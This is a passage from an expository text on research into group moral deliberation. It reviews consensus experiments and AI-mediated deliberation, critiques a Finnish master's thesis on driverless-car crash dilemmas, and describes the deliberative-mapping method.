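Suppose five residents of the town with the delivery robots privately rate how acceptable it is for a robot to film someone who has fallen, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). They answer 2, 3, 6, 7 and 7, an average of 5. After a discussion they agree on 7, and a researcher asks each of them again in private. If they repeat their first answers, the two who answered 2 and 3 accepted a rating they didn't believe in. If they answer 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7, the discussion changed their minds, at least for the moment.

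A researcher who skipped the private re-test would record a 7 either way, and one who skipped the first private judgement couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their answer, because all five might have started at 7. The doctoral thesis *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes earlier studies that left out part of the design. Curşeu and colleagues found in 2020 that discussion led groups of students to favour the greater good more often, but they didn't ask the students again afterwards. Myers and Kaplan did ask people again in 1976, but didn't have them reach a joint decision.

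Like the chatbot poll, these experiments need a comparison, either with other people who answer twice without a discussion or with cases that the group doesn't discuss.

Even the full design doesn't show why a change lasted. A resident who still answers 6 in private may have heard a good argument, or she may not want to contradict the number she agreed to five minutes earlier.

### Groups of three at a TED conference

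Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, ran the largest of these experiments from the stage at two public events. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 3,288 audience members judged four scenarios, and at the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver, 582 people judged two. They rated each action from 0 to 10 and also rated their confidence. Then they formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a joint rating. Groups that couldn't agree wrote down an X, and the speakers stressed that there was no reward for agreeing. In Buenos Aires, people then gave their private ratings again.

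In one of the Buenos Aires scenarios, a laboratory has built an AI that is indistinguishable from human intelligence, and the laboratory's protocol requires researchers to delete the program every night. One day the program reports that it is afraid and asks them not to, but they delete it anyway. The other scenarios were the brother-and-sister story that Haidt had used, a couple who smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family, and an abortion in the 20th week. The table shows the average ratings.

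| Action | Alone, before | Groups that agreed | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Parents smother the baby | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Couple has an abortion | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Researchers delete the AI | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Most people found the deletion acceptable before they discussed it. Compared with the first private ratings, the groups' joint ratings were 0.6 points higher on average, but the private ratings afterwards were only 0.2 points higher. In Vancouver, the average rose from 7.2 alone to 8.1 in the groups, but people weren't re-tested, so nobody knows how much of that larger rise would have lasted. The group averages leave out groups that failed to agree, which may have started with different opinions. The scenario is about how people may treat a machine, whereas most of the research on driverless cars and robots is about how the machine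 should treat people.

About 73% of the Buenos Aires discussions seem to have ended in agreement, based on the numbers of answers in the statistical tests. That is a high rate for two-minute discussions of topics such as abortion, but some groups' first ratings were already close, and agreement was much less likely when they were far apart.

Navajas and colleagues found that, among the more divided groups, those with evenly spread opinions, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed somewhat more often than those in which two people started close together, such as 0, 9 and 10. This suggests that agreement depends more on someone in the middle who can speak to both sides than on two like-minded people winning over the third. Groups were also more likely to agree if the person in the middle was confident and, especially, if the person who found the action least acceptable was not. The researchers call confident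 moderates "confident grays". Such people are not rare, since 29% of those who gave the abortion a 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more.

The private re-test supports this account. In groups that agreed, the person at one end of the scale moved towards the first rating of the person at the other end, and moved further when the middle member was confident. In groups that did not agree, the people at the two ends had no detectable influence on each other.

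To check that people weren't just drifting towards the middle, the researchers had 98 students rate the scenarios twice, with an unrelated quiz in between, and sorted them into imaginary groups of three. Only 13% of those at the extremes changed their ratings, compared with 45% of those in the real groups. But evenly spread imaginary groups also converged slightly more than lopsided ones, so part of the evidence about spread may be a statistical artefact. The evidence about confidence is better, because a confident middle member made no significant difference in the imaginary groups. The researchers didn't assign confidence at random, though, and confident moderates may also be more talkative or likeable. An experimenter could test whether confidence itself has an effect by coaching some moderates to speak with more conviction.

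The results also complicate the well-known finding of group polarisation, studied since the 1960s, in which people's average opinion becomes more extreme after they talk. The average private rating moved away from the midpoint of the scale in 41% of discussions, towards it in 43%, and not at all in the rest. Either shift can happen when a group follows the person whose rating is in the middle. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, so moving towards the middle person's 9 makes the group more extreme.

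### Why groups accept more harm for the greater good

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) tested whether groups lean towards utilitarian or deontological judgements. When people make a utilitarian judgement, they approve of whatever does the most good overall, even if it breaks a moral rule. When they make a deontological judgement, they give priority to rules such as "do not kill" or "do not lie".

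In their first experiment, which Keshmirian's thesis describes in detail, 73 German speakers met in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. Each participant privately judged 16 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. In each dilemma, a character breaks a rule to benefit a larger number of people. Half were classic dilemmas from earlier research, and half were closer to ordinary life. In one of the more ordinary ones, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet because the story would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The groups then discussed eight of the dilemmas for up to three minutes each and agreed on a joint rating for each. Finally, everyone privately judged all 16 again.

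The groups' joint judgements were more utilitarian than their members' private judgements before and after the discussion. The odds of a higher rating were about 45% greater when people judged together than when they first judged alone. However, the discussion did not detectably change their private judgements.

Keshmirian considers three explanations. She favours the explanation that breaking a rule is stressful and that sharing the decision relieves the stress while the group is together. She acknowledges that the researchers had registered the other two hypotheses in advance but not this one. One of those is that people might want to look principled in front of others, but that would have made the groups less utilitarian. The other is that discussion might help people reason better, but better reasoning should also have changed their private judgements.

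The second experiment therefore tested the theory more directly. Groups met online, and the researchers measured participants' anxiety before, during and after the discussion. The groups were again more utilitarian, and participants were less anxious both during the discussion and after it. The lower anxiety afterwards doesn't fit the theory well. If feeling calmer makes people more willing to break rules, their private judgements should have stayed more utilitarian for as long as they stayed calm.

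Majority voting could also explain the difference between groups and individuals, even if nobody changes their mind. As the calculation for random groups of five showed, groups that go with the majority will accept a popular action more often than individuals do. They will also accept an unpopular action less often, so researchers could check for this effect by comparing popular and unpopular actions.

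The Buenos Aires figures also cast doubt on whether the shift really disappears. In a classic dilemma of the same type, about smothering a baby, people's private ratings rose from 4.1 to 4.6 and stayed there after the groups had broken up. Drift could explain only about half of that rise, since students in the no-discussion experiment who had given low ratings raised them by 0.27 points on average the second time. With 73 participants, the Munich experiment could easily have missed a lasting change that small, and people who had just 30 seconds for each second judgement may have repeated what they remembered.

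### More attention to consequences or less to rules

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, examines what changes when people judge together. Groups might care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or be less reluctant to act. In a typical dilemma, all three would produce the same answer, because the proposed action has good consequences, breaks a rule and requires someone to act.

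Researchers can use a mathematical model to separate the effects of consequences, moral rules and a preference for inaction on people's judgements. In the best-known model, by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, a person judges by the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the moral rule with probability N. If they do neither, they prefer to do nothing with probability I, and otherwise approve of the action. When killing one person would do more good than harm, the probability that someone approves is C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). When it would do more harm than good, people who judge by the consequences also reject it, so the probability is only (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

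The table shows what happens with invented values. At the start, C is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5.

| Change | Approve when killing does more good than harm | Approve when killing does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| C rises to 0.4 | 55% | 15% |
| N falls to 0.125 | 55% | 35% |

A researcher who used only dilemmas in which killing does more good would see approval rise to 55% but could not tell why. Including dilemmas in which killing is pointless would help separate the two explanations, because they make opposite predictions about those cases.

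The study's results suggest that groups are more sensitive to consequences than individuals are. They did not differ in their sensitivity to moral rules or in their reluctance to act. This counts against the idea that company makes people more comfortable with breaking rules. It doesn't explain why the effect should fade once people are alone, though consequences may simply be easier to argue about. "It saves four more people" is a reason that everyone in the room can check, while a feeling that the act is wrong is harder to defend to someone who doesn't share it. (Some psychologists also doubt that models of this kind measure moral judgement properly.)

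The finding probably matters for research on driverless cars, although these dilemmas did not involve machines. A panel that discusses whether a car should sacrifice its passenger may approve of the sacrifice more often than people who answer a survey alone. People who think the number of deaths should decide the matter would see that as an improvement, while those who think the passenger has a right not to be sacrificed would suspect that the discussion favoured the arguments that are easiest to make.

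Replacing the human group with AI models wouldn't avoid the problem. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six language models and found that the models also became more utilitarian in groups. However, the mechanism differed from the one in human groups, so a simulated panel might match a human one on familiar dilemmas but differ from it on new ones.

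### Judgements that last only as long as the meeting

*Deliberation and Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had real money at stake, unlike in moral dilemmas on paper. The 216 participants divided sums between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some discussed the division with people who had similar views, and others in mixed groups. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while others adopted the middle proposal. All types of group moved towards a fairer split, although theories of group polarisation predict that like-minded people will push one another towards extremes. Selfish people in mixed groups gave up the most, and generous people kept slightly more than before.

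These effects vanished when participants decided alone again, perhaps because they had only gone along with the group, as the Munich participants seem to have done. But deciding how to spend money is different from judging what is right, and a person might become convinced that sharing is fairer and still keep the money when nobody is watching.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming to a group. In normative conformity, people go along because they want acceptance or fear disapproval. In informational conformity, they take other people's answers as evidence of what is correct, so their private opinion changes too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, the classic demonstration of how strong group pressure can be, people agreed with a unanimous group that two plainly different lines were the same length. Keshmirian reviews studies that found both kinds of conformity on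 moral questions. In one study, people changed their private attitudes after learning what the majority thought, while in another they changed only what they said in public.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared pressure from people with pressure from a machine. Researchers at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank ran the study with 165 participants. Some joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers to 18 dilemmas. On 12 of the dilemmas, those answers went against common moral opinion. Each participant answered aloud after hearing four of the actors, then wrote an answer on a private form. Other participants heard recorded answers in a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI system. For some of them, the recordings also included a short philosophical reason. A control group answered without any influence.

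In the video calls, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from what they wrote down. In the groups with the supposed AI, 2.6% differed when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. An organiser who recorded only the calls would therefore have been wrong about most of the answers. One participant in the AI group said in an interview afterwards that a crowd might judge her, but an AI could do nothing to her.

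Venerina and colleagues also conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority, and that it changes what they really think. The evidence for this is much weaker. Their measure of conformity is hard to interpret because they counted closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, even though that group was under no pressure. Participants also didn't answer privately before they heard the AI, so someone who says and writes the same thing may have changed their mind or may have thought so all along.

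The experiment is a warning for anyone studying consensus, but its conditions were extreme. Six actors who never change their position put more pressure on a person than most real groups do. A jury that votes by anonymous ballot, as the English jurors did, avoids much of the problem.

### The Habermas Machine

Another way to reduce the pressure is to keep the members of a group apart. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind. In experiments, 5,734 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to one another.

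Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One part of the system drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions as votes in a simulated election and showed the group the top candidates, which the members then ranked themselves. The members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the system produced revised statements, and the members ranked those. Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the session. The experiment therefore has the same three stages as the others, with the mediator in place of a conversation.

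Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, and the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had received some training and a cash incentive, but they were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism.

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the percentage of the group on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison group, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their division didn't change. Reading other opinions therefore isn't enough to reduce division, but this comparison didn't test whether the system works better than talking, because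 those people didn't talk either.

Opinions moved towards the original majority somewhat more often than towards the minority, but the system's statements still reflected minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of the members of divided groups, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members may also have endorsed a statement because it described their disagreement fairly, which would be closer to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus than to agreement on an answer.

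The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who resembled the British population in age, ethnicity and other characteristics. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, which also tested whether separate groups move in the same direction. They did on five questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. However, the groups shared a mediator, which could have pushed them all the same way if it favoured one side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and how opinions moved, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

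*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but questions what they mean for deliberation between people, and argues that AI should support the human relationships involved. The objection has some force. Although the wheelchair user who was trapped by a robot could describe it in her paragraph, the others would read her story only as part of a summary. The system also cannot check facts, so it would pass on a false belief about what the robots do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models perform such tasks.

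The questions were about British politics and society, so the results don't show what people would conclude about machines. Researchers could use the system to discuss driverless cars or care robots, but people who distrust AI might decline to take part, as they probably did with Anthropic's interviews.

### Interviews and focus groups compared

The experiments so far compare judgements, but researchers who want the range of views also need to know whether people mention more ideas alone or in a group. Greg Guest and colleagues tested this in 2017 by randomly assigning African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to individual interviews or focus groups about their health and how they sought care. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a group discussion may be more talkative than people who prefer an interview.

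Men in the individual interviews produced a broader range of ideas per person. Similarly, research on brainstorming has long found that people who work separately come up with more ideas in total than the same number working together, largely because only one member of a group can speak at a time. Six people in a 90-minute group have at most 15 minutes each. Interviewing them separately for 90 minutes would give each person six times as long, but would take nine hours of the interviewer's time instead of an hour and a half. A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore still hear more ideas from groups.

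More surprisingly, some kinds of sensitive personal information came up more often in the focus groups, perhaps because it is easier to admit to something after another man has. The same may not apply to unpopular moral opinions, since the people on the Russian video calls often hid theirs. But they faced a unanimous majority, and a single ally might have made them braver. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell sharply when just one other person gave the right answer.

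## A Finnish study that interviewed five people and then brought them together

Greg Guest's comparison of interviews and focus groups put different men in each, so it couldn't show what happens to a person's opinion when he moves from an interview to a group. Saarinen interviewed five people about driverless cars and then brought them together to see whether they could agree. His study is a master's thesis in information systems with a single group, so its results can't be generalized to Finns, let alone to the public in general. But it uses both methods with the same people and the same questions, and he reports enough detail to check most of his conclusions against the votes.

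### Five people and five crashes

The participants were a woman of 56 (whom Saarinen calls P1), a man of 23 (P2), a man of 54 (P3), a woman of 25 (P4) and a man of 25 (P5). Saarinen wanted people who could explain their moral views, which in practice mostly meant people with at least a bachelor's degree. He sent them a two-page summary of the technology and of general ethical guidelines. In December 2023 he interviewed each of them in their own homes, in Finnish, for 31 to 43 minutes.

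Every interview covered the same five scenarios, with the participant as a passenger in a car that cannot stop in time. In the first, three pedestrians step onto a crossing painted only the day before, which is missing from the car's map. The car can hit them or swerve onto the pavement, where it might injure a bystander. In the second, a faulty traffic light misleads the car, which must either hit one pedestrian or swerve into a truck and seriously injure its three passengers. The third is a choice between one passenger and a jogger who appears suddenly but has broken no law, and the fourth is between one passenger and three jaywalkers. In the fifth, the traffic lights fail, and a child and an elderly person step out from opposite sides of the road. The car will hit the child if it stays on course and the elderly person if it swerves.

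In the second scenario, with three passengers and one pedestrian, people who want the fewest deaths have to disagree with people who think passengers should carry the risk. Many surveys don't separate these two views. When Bonnefon and his colleagues asked about one passenger and ten pedestrians, both groups would have given the same answer.

The five met on Microsoft Teams on 15 January 2024, about four weeks after the interviews, and talked for 72 minutes under the Finnish house rules, with Saarinen as facilitator. They had about 14 minutes per scenario, compared with the two or three minutes that groups had in the Buenos Aires and Munich experiments. Saarinen hoped that everyone would agree but would accept three votes out of five, which he calls a "majority consensus". With five voters and two options, one option always has at least three votes, so the group had met this target in every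 scenario before anyone spoke, and the useful information is in how the votes changed.

| Scenario | In the interviews | After the group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three pedestrians or one bystander | 3–2 for hitting the three pedestrians | 3–2 for hitting the three pedestrians |
| 2. One pedestrian or three passengers | 3–2 for hitting the pedestrian | 5–0 for injuring the passengers |
| 3. One jogger or one passenger | 4–1 for injuring the passenger | 5–0 for injuring the passenger |
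| 4. Three jaywalkers or one passenger | 4–1 for hitting the jaywalkers | 5–0 for hitting the jaywalkers |
| 5. A child or an elderly person | 3–2 for sparing the child | 4–1 for staying on course and hitting the child |

Seven of the 25 answers changed. The participants had not been unanimous on any scenario in the interviews, and they ended up unanimous on three.

### Why the passengers should carry the risk

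Saarinen found three main themes in the interview transcripts. He calls the first "harm confinement", limiting in advance whom the car may harm. Participants who chose to hit the three pedestrians in the first scenario argued that a car should not involve people outside the original situation, because otherwise anyone could become a victim whenever the software calculated that hitting them would reduce total harm. P5 went further and wanted the people in the car always to bear the risk, because pedestrians should not have to worry that a "missile" might hit them at any moment. P1 pointed out that passengers have chosen to get into a driverless car, while people crossing the road have not chosen to meet one.

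All five participants rejected lack of control as an excuse for passengers in a driverless car, because the passengers had chosen to use it. P1 and P3 added that people can be responsible for this choice only if they have a chance to learn how the car makes its decisions. Some of the experts in the Basel interviews also argued that the occupant had accepted the risk.

Harm confinement is less useful as a theme than it appears, because Saarinen also counts choosing the fewest injuries as confinement "in terms of harm quantity". Both answers to the second scenario therefore fit the theme, even though he acknowledges that the two kinds of confinement exclude each other. He leaves out confinement by quantity when he concludes that people want harm "confined, not minimised".

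The second theme is predictability. Participants wanted to know which rules the car follows and how it will react to what they do. P1 feared a "wild west" if obeying the traffic rules did not make people safer. P3 thought the software would be unreliable enough without having to deal with people who follow no rules. P5 suspected companies would cut corners inside a system that customers could never inspect.

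The third theme, moral acceptance, covers more personal reactions and opinions about regulation. All five said they would need to know that the manufacturer had dealt with rare dilemmas before they would use a driverless car or let people close to them use one. P3 said people's sense of safety depends much more on whether something is possible than on how probable it is. Three participants thought it would be immoral to let owners choose the ethical settings, while P4 would allow minor adjustments. P2 favoured letting owners choose, partly because agreeing on a common rule might take a long time and partly because human drivers already act on their own instincts.

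### The rule and its consequences

Saarinen derived what he calls the harm confinement model from the votes and the themes. Under this model, the car may never harm anyone outside the original situation. Within that situation, it harms its own user by default, but if someone else has caused the danger by breaking the law, it harms that person instead. The number of victims and personal features such as age make no difference. In his example, the car hits a pedestrian who has broken the law rather than injure its passenger or swerve towards a bystander.

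His thesis opens with a different case, in which two children run a red light in front of a driverless car while a man waits on the pavement. Under the rule, the car may not swerve towards the man. The children broke the law, so the car would hit them to protect its passenger. It could not make an exception for their age, because age is not supposed to count. But most people hold a small child less responsible than an adult for running into the road. A car that assigns harm by responsibility would therefore need the ability to estimate people's ages, which the group voted against giving it.

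The ban on harming outsiders is the strictest part of the rule and has the weakest support. It comes from the first scenario, where the vote was 3–2 and nobody changed their mind. The thesis doesn't give the reasons of the two who would have swerved. The form described serious injury to at least some of the three pedestrians but only a possible injury to the bystander. The majority may have felt strongly about protecting outsiders, or they may not have noticed this difference.

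In the second, third and fourth scenarios, the car can injure its passengers only by hitting a large truck. The truck presumably has a driver, who is an outsider too. The form doesn't mention any danger to the driver, so participants were probably meant to ignore it. A concrete wall would have tested the same idea without this complication.

Saarinen is wrong to present harm confinement as missing from the existing literature, and to believe that his model is the first to focus on people's roles and responsibility. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) had already criticised harm minimisation for ignoring the difference between people involved in an impending crash and people who are not. The German ethics commission's rule 9 forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. Saarinen quotes this rule, but mistakes it for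 part of Germany's later Act on Autonomous Driving.

He also cites *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), in which Kauppinen argues that merely choosing to use a self-driving vehicle typically makes a person liable to some of the harm. Kauppinen's version is more careful because it applies to people who take part voluntarily and have reasonable alternatives. A blind woman in a village without a bus has less choice than P1 had in mind, and a child in the back seat has none. Under Saarinen's rule, the car would treat them both like any other user.

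People with no technical background reached a position close to one that philosophers defend. They might have reached it on their own, or the ethical guidelines in the briefing might have influenced them. The thesis doesn't reproduce the briefing, so readers can't check which.

Saarinen also concludes that deontology fits the participants' preferences better than utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice. However, he describes a deontological car as one that can follow whatever rule people agree on, so deontology would have fitted any result the group reached, including a vote to spare children.

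The thesis is meant to describe a car that the public would accept, but Saarinen doesn't report asking anyone whether they would buy a car that harms its user by default. P2 argued in the group that self-sacrifice is a lot to ask and might slow the adoption of driverless cars. Others agreed but still thought it wrong to sacrifice the pedestrian. Saarinen thinks his findings conflict with those of Bonnefon and his colleagues, because his participants were willing to sacrifice passengers even when they pictured themselves in the car. But Bonnefon's American participants also approved of such cars and were only reluctant to buy one. The five Finns could easily feel the same way.

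### Whether people give up on age when they have to defend it

Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young, and so did P1, P2 and P3 in their interviews. After the group discussion, only P3 still did. Saarinen infers that people may favour prioritising by age only in studies where they don't have to defend it. He recommends that researchers leave age out unless participants have to justify their answers.

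But P1, P2 and P3 already had to justify their answers in the interviews, because the form stated that their reasons mattered more than their choices. P3 said that an eight-year-old most likely has more years left than an 80-year-old. P2 thought the elderly person might also want the car to save the child. Both arguments are reasonable, whether or not they are right. In the group, participants had to defend their answers to one another as well as to the interviewer.

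In his interview, P3 had said he thought most people would choose to hit the elderly person if they had to hit somebody, but that "saying it out loud is quite difficult". If he was right, P1 and P2 may have kept their preference and merely stopped expressing it. Saarinen wonders whether P3 would have held out if the group had met in person instead of online. The setting would probably make no difference if only the quality of the arguments mattered.

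The argument that seems to have persuaded P1 and P2 also had little to do with whose life should come first. Saarinen attributes their change mostly to P5, who objected to giving a car the ability to classify people in real time. In his interview, P5 had said that such a car would need a database and a totalitarian surveillance system behind it. Someone can agree with all of this and still think that a child's death is worse than an old person's. (P5 may also have overestimated the technology required, since a camera might distinguish a child from an adult by height without identifying either of them.)

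The researchers could have separated the two issues by asking P1 and P2 whether they would still want the child spared if the same choice faced a human driver, or a car whose sensors could measure only height. If they said yes, the discussion had changed their opinion about what machines should be able to do, and if they said no, it had changed their opinion about age.

P5's objection wasn't entirely new to them either. Saarinen had written on the interview form that sparing the child would require the car to scan and rank people in real time. All five participants agreed in their interviews that this was deeply problematic, but three spared the child anyway. P5's version may have been more convincing because he explained what the ability might lead to, or because the same point is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who will hear the reply. The form also included no similar warning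 about a car that treats a child in its path like anyone else, so participants received a reason against only one option.

People who voted against using age were also voting for the car to stay on course, so someone who dislikes cars that swerve into people would have voted the same way. A researcher could separate these two reasons by putting the elderly person in the car's path for half of the participants. Those who think age is irrelevant should then be equally willing to swerve in both versions, while those who want to spare the child would swerve only when the child is in the way.

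Evidence from other studies doesn't support Saarinen's inference either. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people chose to treat children and the elderly equally when they had that option, even though they didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. Saarinen's own literature review also describes a study designed to make people impartial by having them choose without knowing whether they would be the younger or the older victim. They preferred to leave the outcome to chance when the age difference was small, but they still preferred to save the younger person when it was large.

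### How the group changed its mind

The votes make it unlikely that the participants simply gave in to the majority. In the second and fifth scenarios, the side that started with two of the five votes won. Five of the seven changes were towards these initial minorities, which is unusual, since opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments moved somewhat more often towards the original majority. In each of the two scenarios, at least one participant must have switched while most of the group still agreed with them, or have come to the meeting with a new opinion.

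However, a single switch was enough to turn a 3–2 majority into a minority. Anyone who switched after that joined the larger side, so some of the five changes may still have come from conformity. In the third and fourth scenarios, P2 and P4 each started alone against the other four and then switched to the majority's side.

P5 may also have been unusually influential. He is the only participant whose interview answers match the group's final answers in all four scenarios where anyone changed their mind. Saarinen describes him as the most vocal supporter of putting the risk on the car's users and credits him with most of the change on age. The group's answers look more like the opinions of this persuasive 25-year-old man than the "moral average" Saarinen calls them, though he may simply have had the best arguments. A different group might have had an equally persuasive member who thought the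 choice should depend on the number of victims.

The three unanimous results are also less impressive together than separately. Once the participants had agreed to injure three passengers to spare one pedestrian, they could hardly refuse to injure one passenger to spare one jogger. Saarinen himself finds the second agreement unsurprising after the first. P4 had wanted to spare the three jaywalkers to minimise total harm, but to defend that answer she would have had to reopen the group's decision in the second scenario that numbers should not settle the matter. Her argument might have had a better chance if the group had started with the jaywalkers.

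Saarinen's account leaves it unclear how many times P4 changed her mind. He writes in one passage that she strongly opposed minimising total harm in her interview answer to the second scenario, and in another that she had first supported it and then changed her mind. Nobody can now check which is correct. He recorded the group session but did not transcribe it, and he later destroyed all the data because every participant had chosen that option on the consent form. He was right to respect their wishes, but an anonymised transcript, published with their permission, would have been much more useful.

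In the experiments by Keshmirian and her colleagues, groups were more willing than individuals to break a moral rule for the greater good. This group moved the other way on the second scenario, from three votes for the fewest injuries to none. The difference is worth examining in a larger study, though one group's result isn't enough to contradict several experiments, and these participants had much more time. The content of the dilemmas may also matter. The passengers had chosen to get in, which is as easy to argue in a group as the number of victims, whereas the victim in a typical dilemma about killing one person to save several has done nothing to create the danger.

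### Whether the study validated discourse ethics

Saarinen compares the group discussion to a "survival of the fittest" among moral positions. He goes much too far when he claims to have validated discourse ethics as a tool for research on driverless cars and sees no reason why it wouldn't also work in forming a consensus across society.

To validate a discussion method based on discourse ethics, a researcher has to show that it produces agreement that rests on good reasons. Saarinen showed only that five people agreed on some things. Nearly three-quarters of the groups in Buenos Aires also seem to have reached agreement, in two minutes and without house rules. To show that the rules made a difference, he would have needed some groups that followed them and others that just talked. He would also have needed a comparison group that had no discussion, because some participants may have changed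 their minds in the four weeks between the interviews and the meeting.

A researcher also has to check whether participants followed the rules, including whether they had equal chances to speak and whether every objection received an answer. Saarinen thought transcribing the session was unnecessary because he already knew each person's reasons from the interviews. But the reasons that changed people's minds came up in the session, and a study of deliberation needs those most. His interviews produced about 10,000 words from just under three hours of recordings, so at the same rate the group session would have added only about 4,000.

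As facilitator, Saarinen was supposed to be neutral, and there is no evidence that he wasn't. But he had interviewed all five participants and knew their answers, and he alone analysed the results. In the thesis, he also calls priority by age an "immoral position". If he already held this view in January, he could have unknowingly revealed it through his summaries or his choice of whom to ask for more detail. The house rules came from an article by his supervisor, Jani Koskinen, and colleagues. It is normal for a student to use a supervisor's method, but the study is not an independent test of it.

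A group of five also falls far short of including all stakeholders, as Koskinen and colleagues require, and this group was unusually uniform. The participants were all aged 23 to 26 or 53 to 56, so when they discussed whether to hit a child or an elderly person, none of them was close to either victim's age. Saarinen acknowledges that the participants were few and had similar cultural and educational backgrounds. He also reports that their answers were surprisingly rational, but choosing people he expected to argue well made that result more likely.

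The thesis shows that the procedure is practical. Five people without technical expertise worked through five unpleasant dilemmas in 72 minutes and took positions on all of them. Saarinen had interviewed them first, so he knew what each person thought before the discussion and why. The study also shows that a preference for the fewest injuries is not always stable. Three educated adults held it in December and had given it up by the end of a discussion in January, apparently because others argued that passengers accept a risk when they get into the car. A single group can't show how often this would happen.

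A private re-test would have been useful and taken very little effort. Saarinen could have emailed the five scenarios to each participant a week after the meeting and asked them to answer alone. P1 and P2 could have told him, without the others listening, whether they still thought the car should hit the child.

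## Other ways of joining individual and group methods

Saarinen interviewed five people and then asked them to agree. Other researchers combine individual and group methods in a different order, or without asking for agreement. Some collect opinions from people who never meet and turn those opinions into rules for a chatbot.

### Mapping the options for a kidney shortage

In Britain in the early 2000s, many more people were waiting for a kidney transplant than there were kidneys from donors. Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007), in *Deliberative mapping*, used this problem to develop a method in which members of the public and specialists assess the same options, question each other and then assess them again. (They asked how the country should deal with the shortage, not which patient should get a kidney.)

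The specialists worked mostly alone. According to STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, researchers interviewed each of them one to one at the start and at the end, and brought them together with the public for a workshop in between. The public met in four panels in north London, six times each over three months. The researchers divided the panels by gender and social background, because people need to feel confident enough to take on a demanding task. The Deliberative Mapping team's guide for facilitators sets out what happens in each session:

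1. Panellists discuss why they came and what they know and value, and the researchers introduce the problem.
2. Panellists discuss a list of options that the researchers have prepared, and can add their own.
3. They work alone, then in pairs, then as a group to agree on criteria for judging the options.
4. Each panellist scores every option against the criteria and puts the scores on posters for the panel to discuss. The panel also chooses questions for the specialists.
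5. After the joint workshop, each panellist revises the scores and divides 100 points among the criteria according to their importance.
6. The panel reviews the results and the process.

Each person's ranking comes from multiplying each option's scores by the weights of the criteria and adding the results. In an invented example that shows what this adds to a vote, three residents compare a delivery robot that stops, films and calls for help with one that calls for help and drives on. They give each robot two scores out of 100, one for how much it helps the person who fell and one for how well it protects privacy.

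| Resident | Weights (help, privacy) | Stop and film (help, privacy) | Call and drive on (help, privacy) | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 70, 30 | 90, 20 | 50, 80 | 69 for filming, 59 for driving on |
| Emil | 40, 60 | 90, 20 | 50, 80 | 48 for filming, 68 for driving on |
| Frida | 70, 30 | 50, 20 | 50, 80 | 41 for filming, 59 for driving on |

A vote would record two to one for driving on. The scores show that Emil and Frida prefer driving on for different reasons. Emil agrees with Dina about what each robot would achieve but cares more about privacy. Frida has the same priorities as Dina but doubts that stopping and filming would help anyone. If ambulance staff told the workshop that films help them decide what equipment to bring, Frida might raise her score from 50 to 90 and end up with Dina's ranking. Emil already believes the films are useful, so the same evidence wouldn't change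 his mind.

People can also give a range of scores when they are unsure. If Dina scores filming anywhere from 60 to 90 for help, its total is between 48 and 69. Driving on totals 59, so either option could score higher, and her preference depends on a fact she doesn't know.

STEPS Centre says the aim is to reveal differences of opinion, not to reach consensus, and that any common ground is more robust for having been tested this way. The point about common ground seems reasonable, because an option that ranks near the top for people with different priorities, and for both specialists and the public, has passed a harder test than a show of hands at the end of one meeting. Burgess and colleagues likewise conclude that the method can document both shared and divergent judgements.

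However, the scores are not fully independent. Panellists see one another's first scores on the posters, so some may adjust theirs to fit in. They also have to agree on the criteria, so if the panel drops privacy from the list, Emil cannot record his objection, and his scores will look like Dina's.

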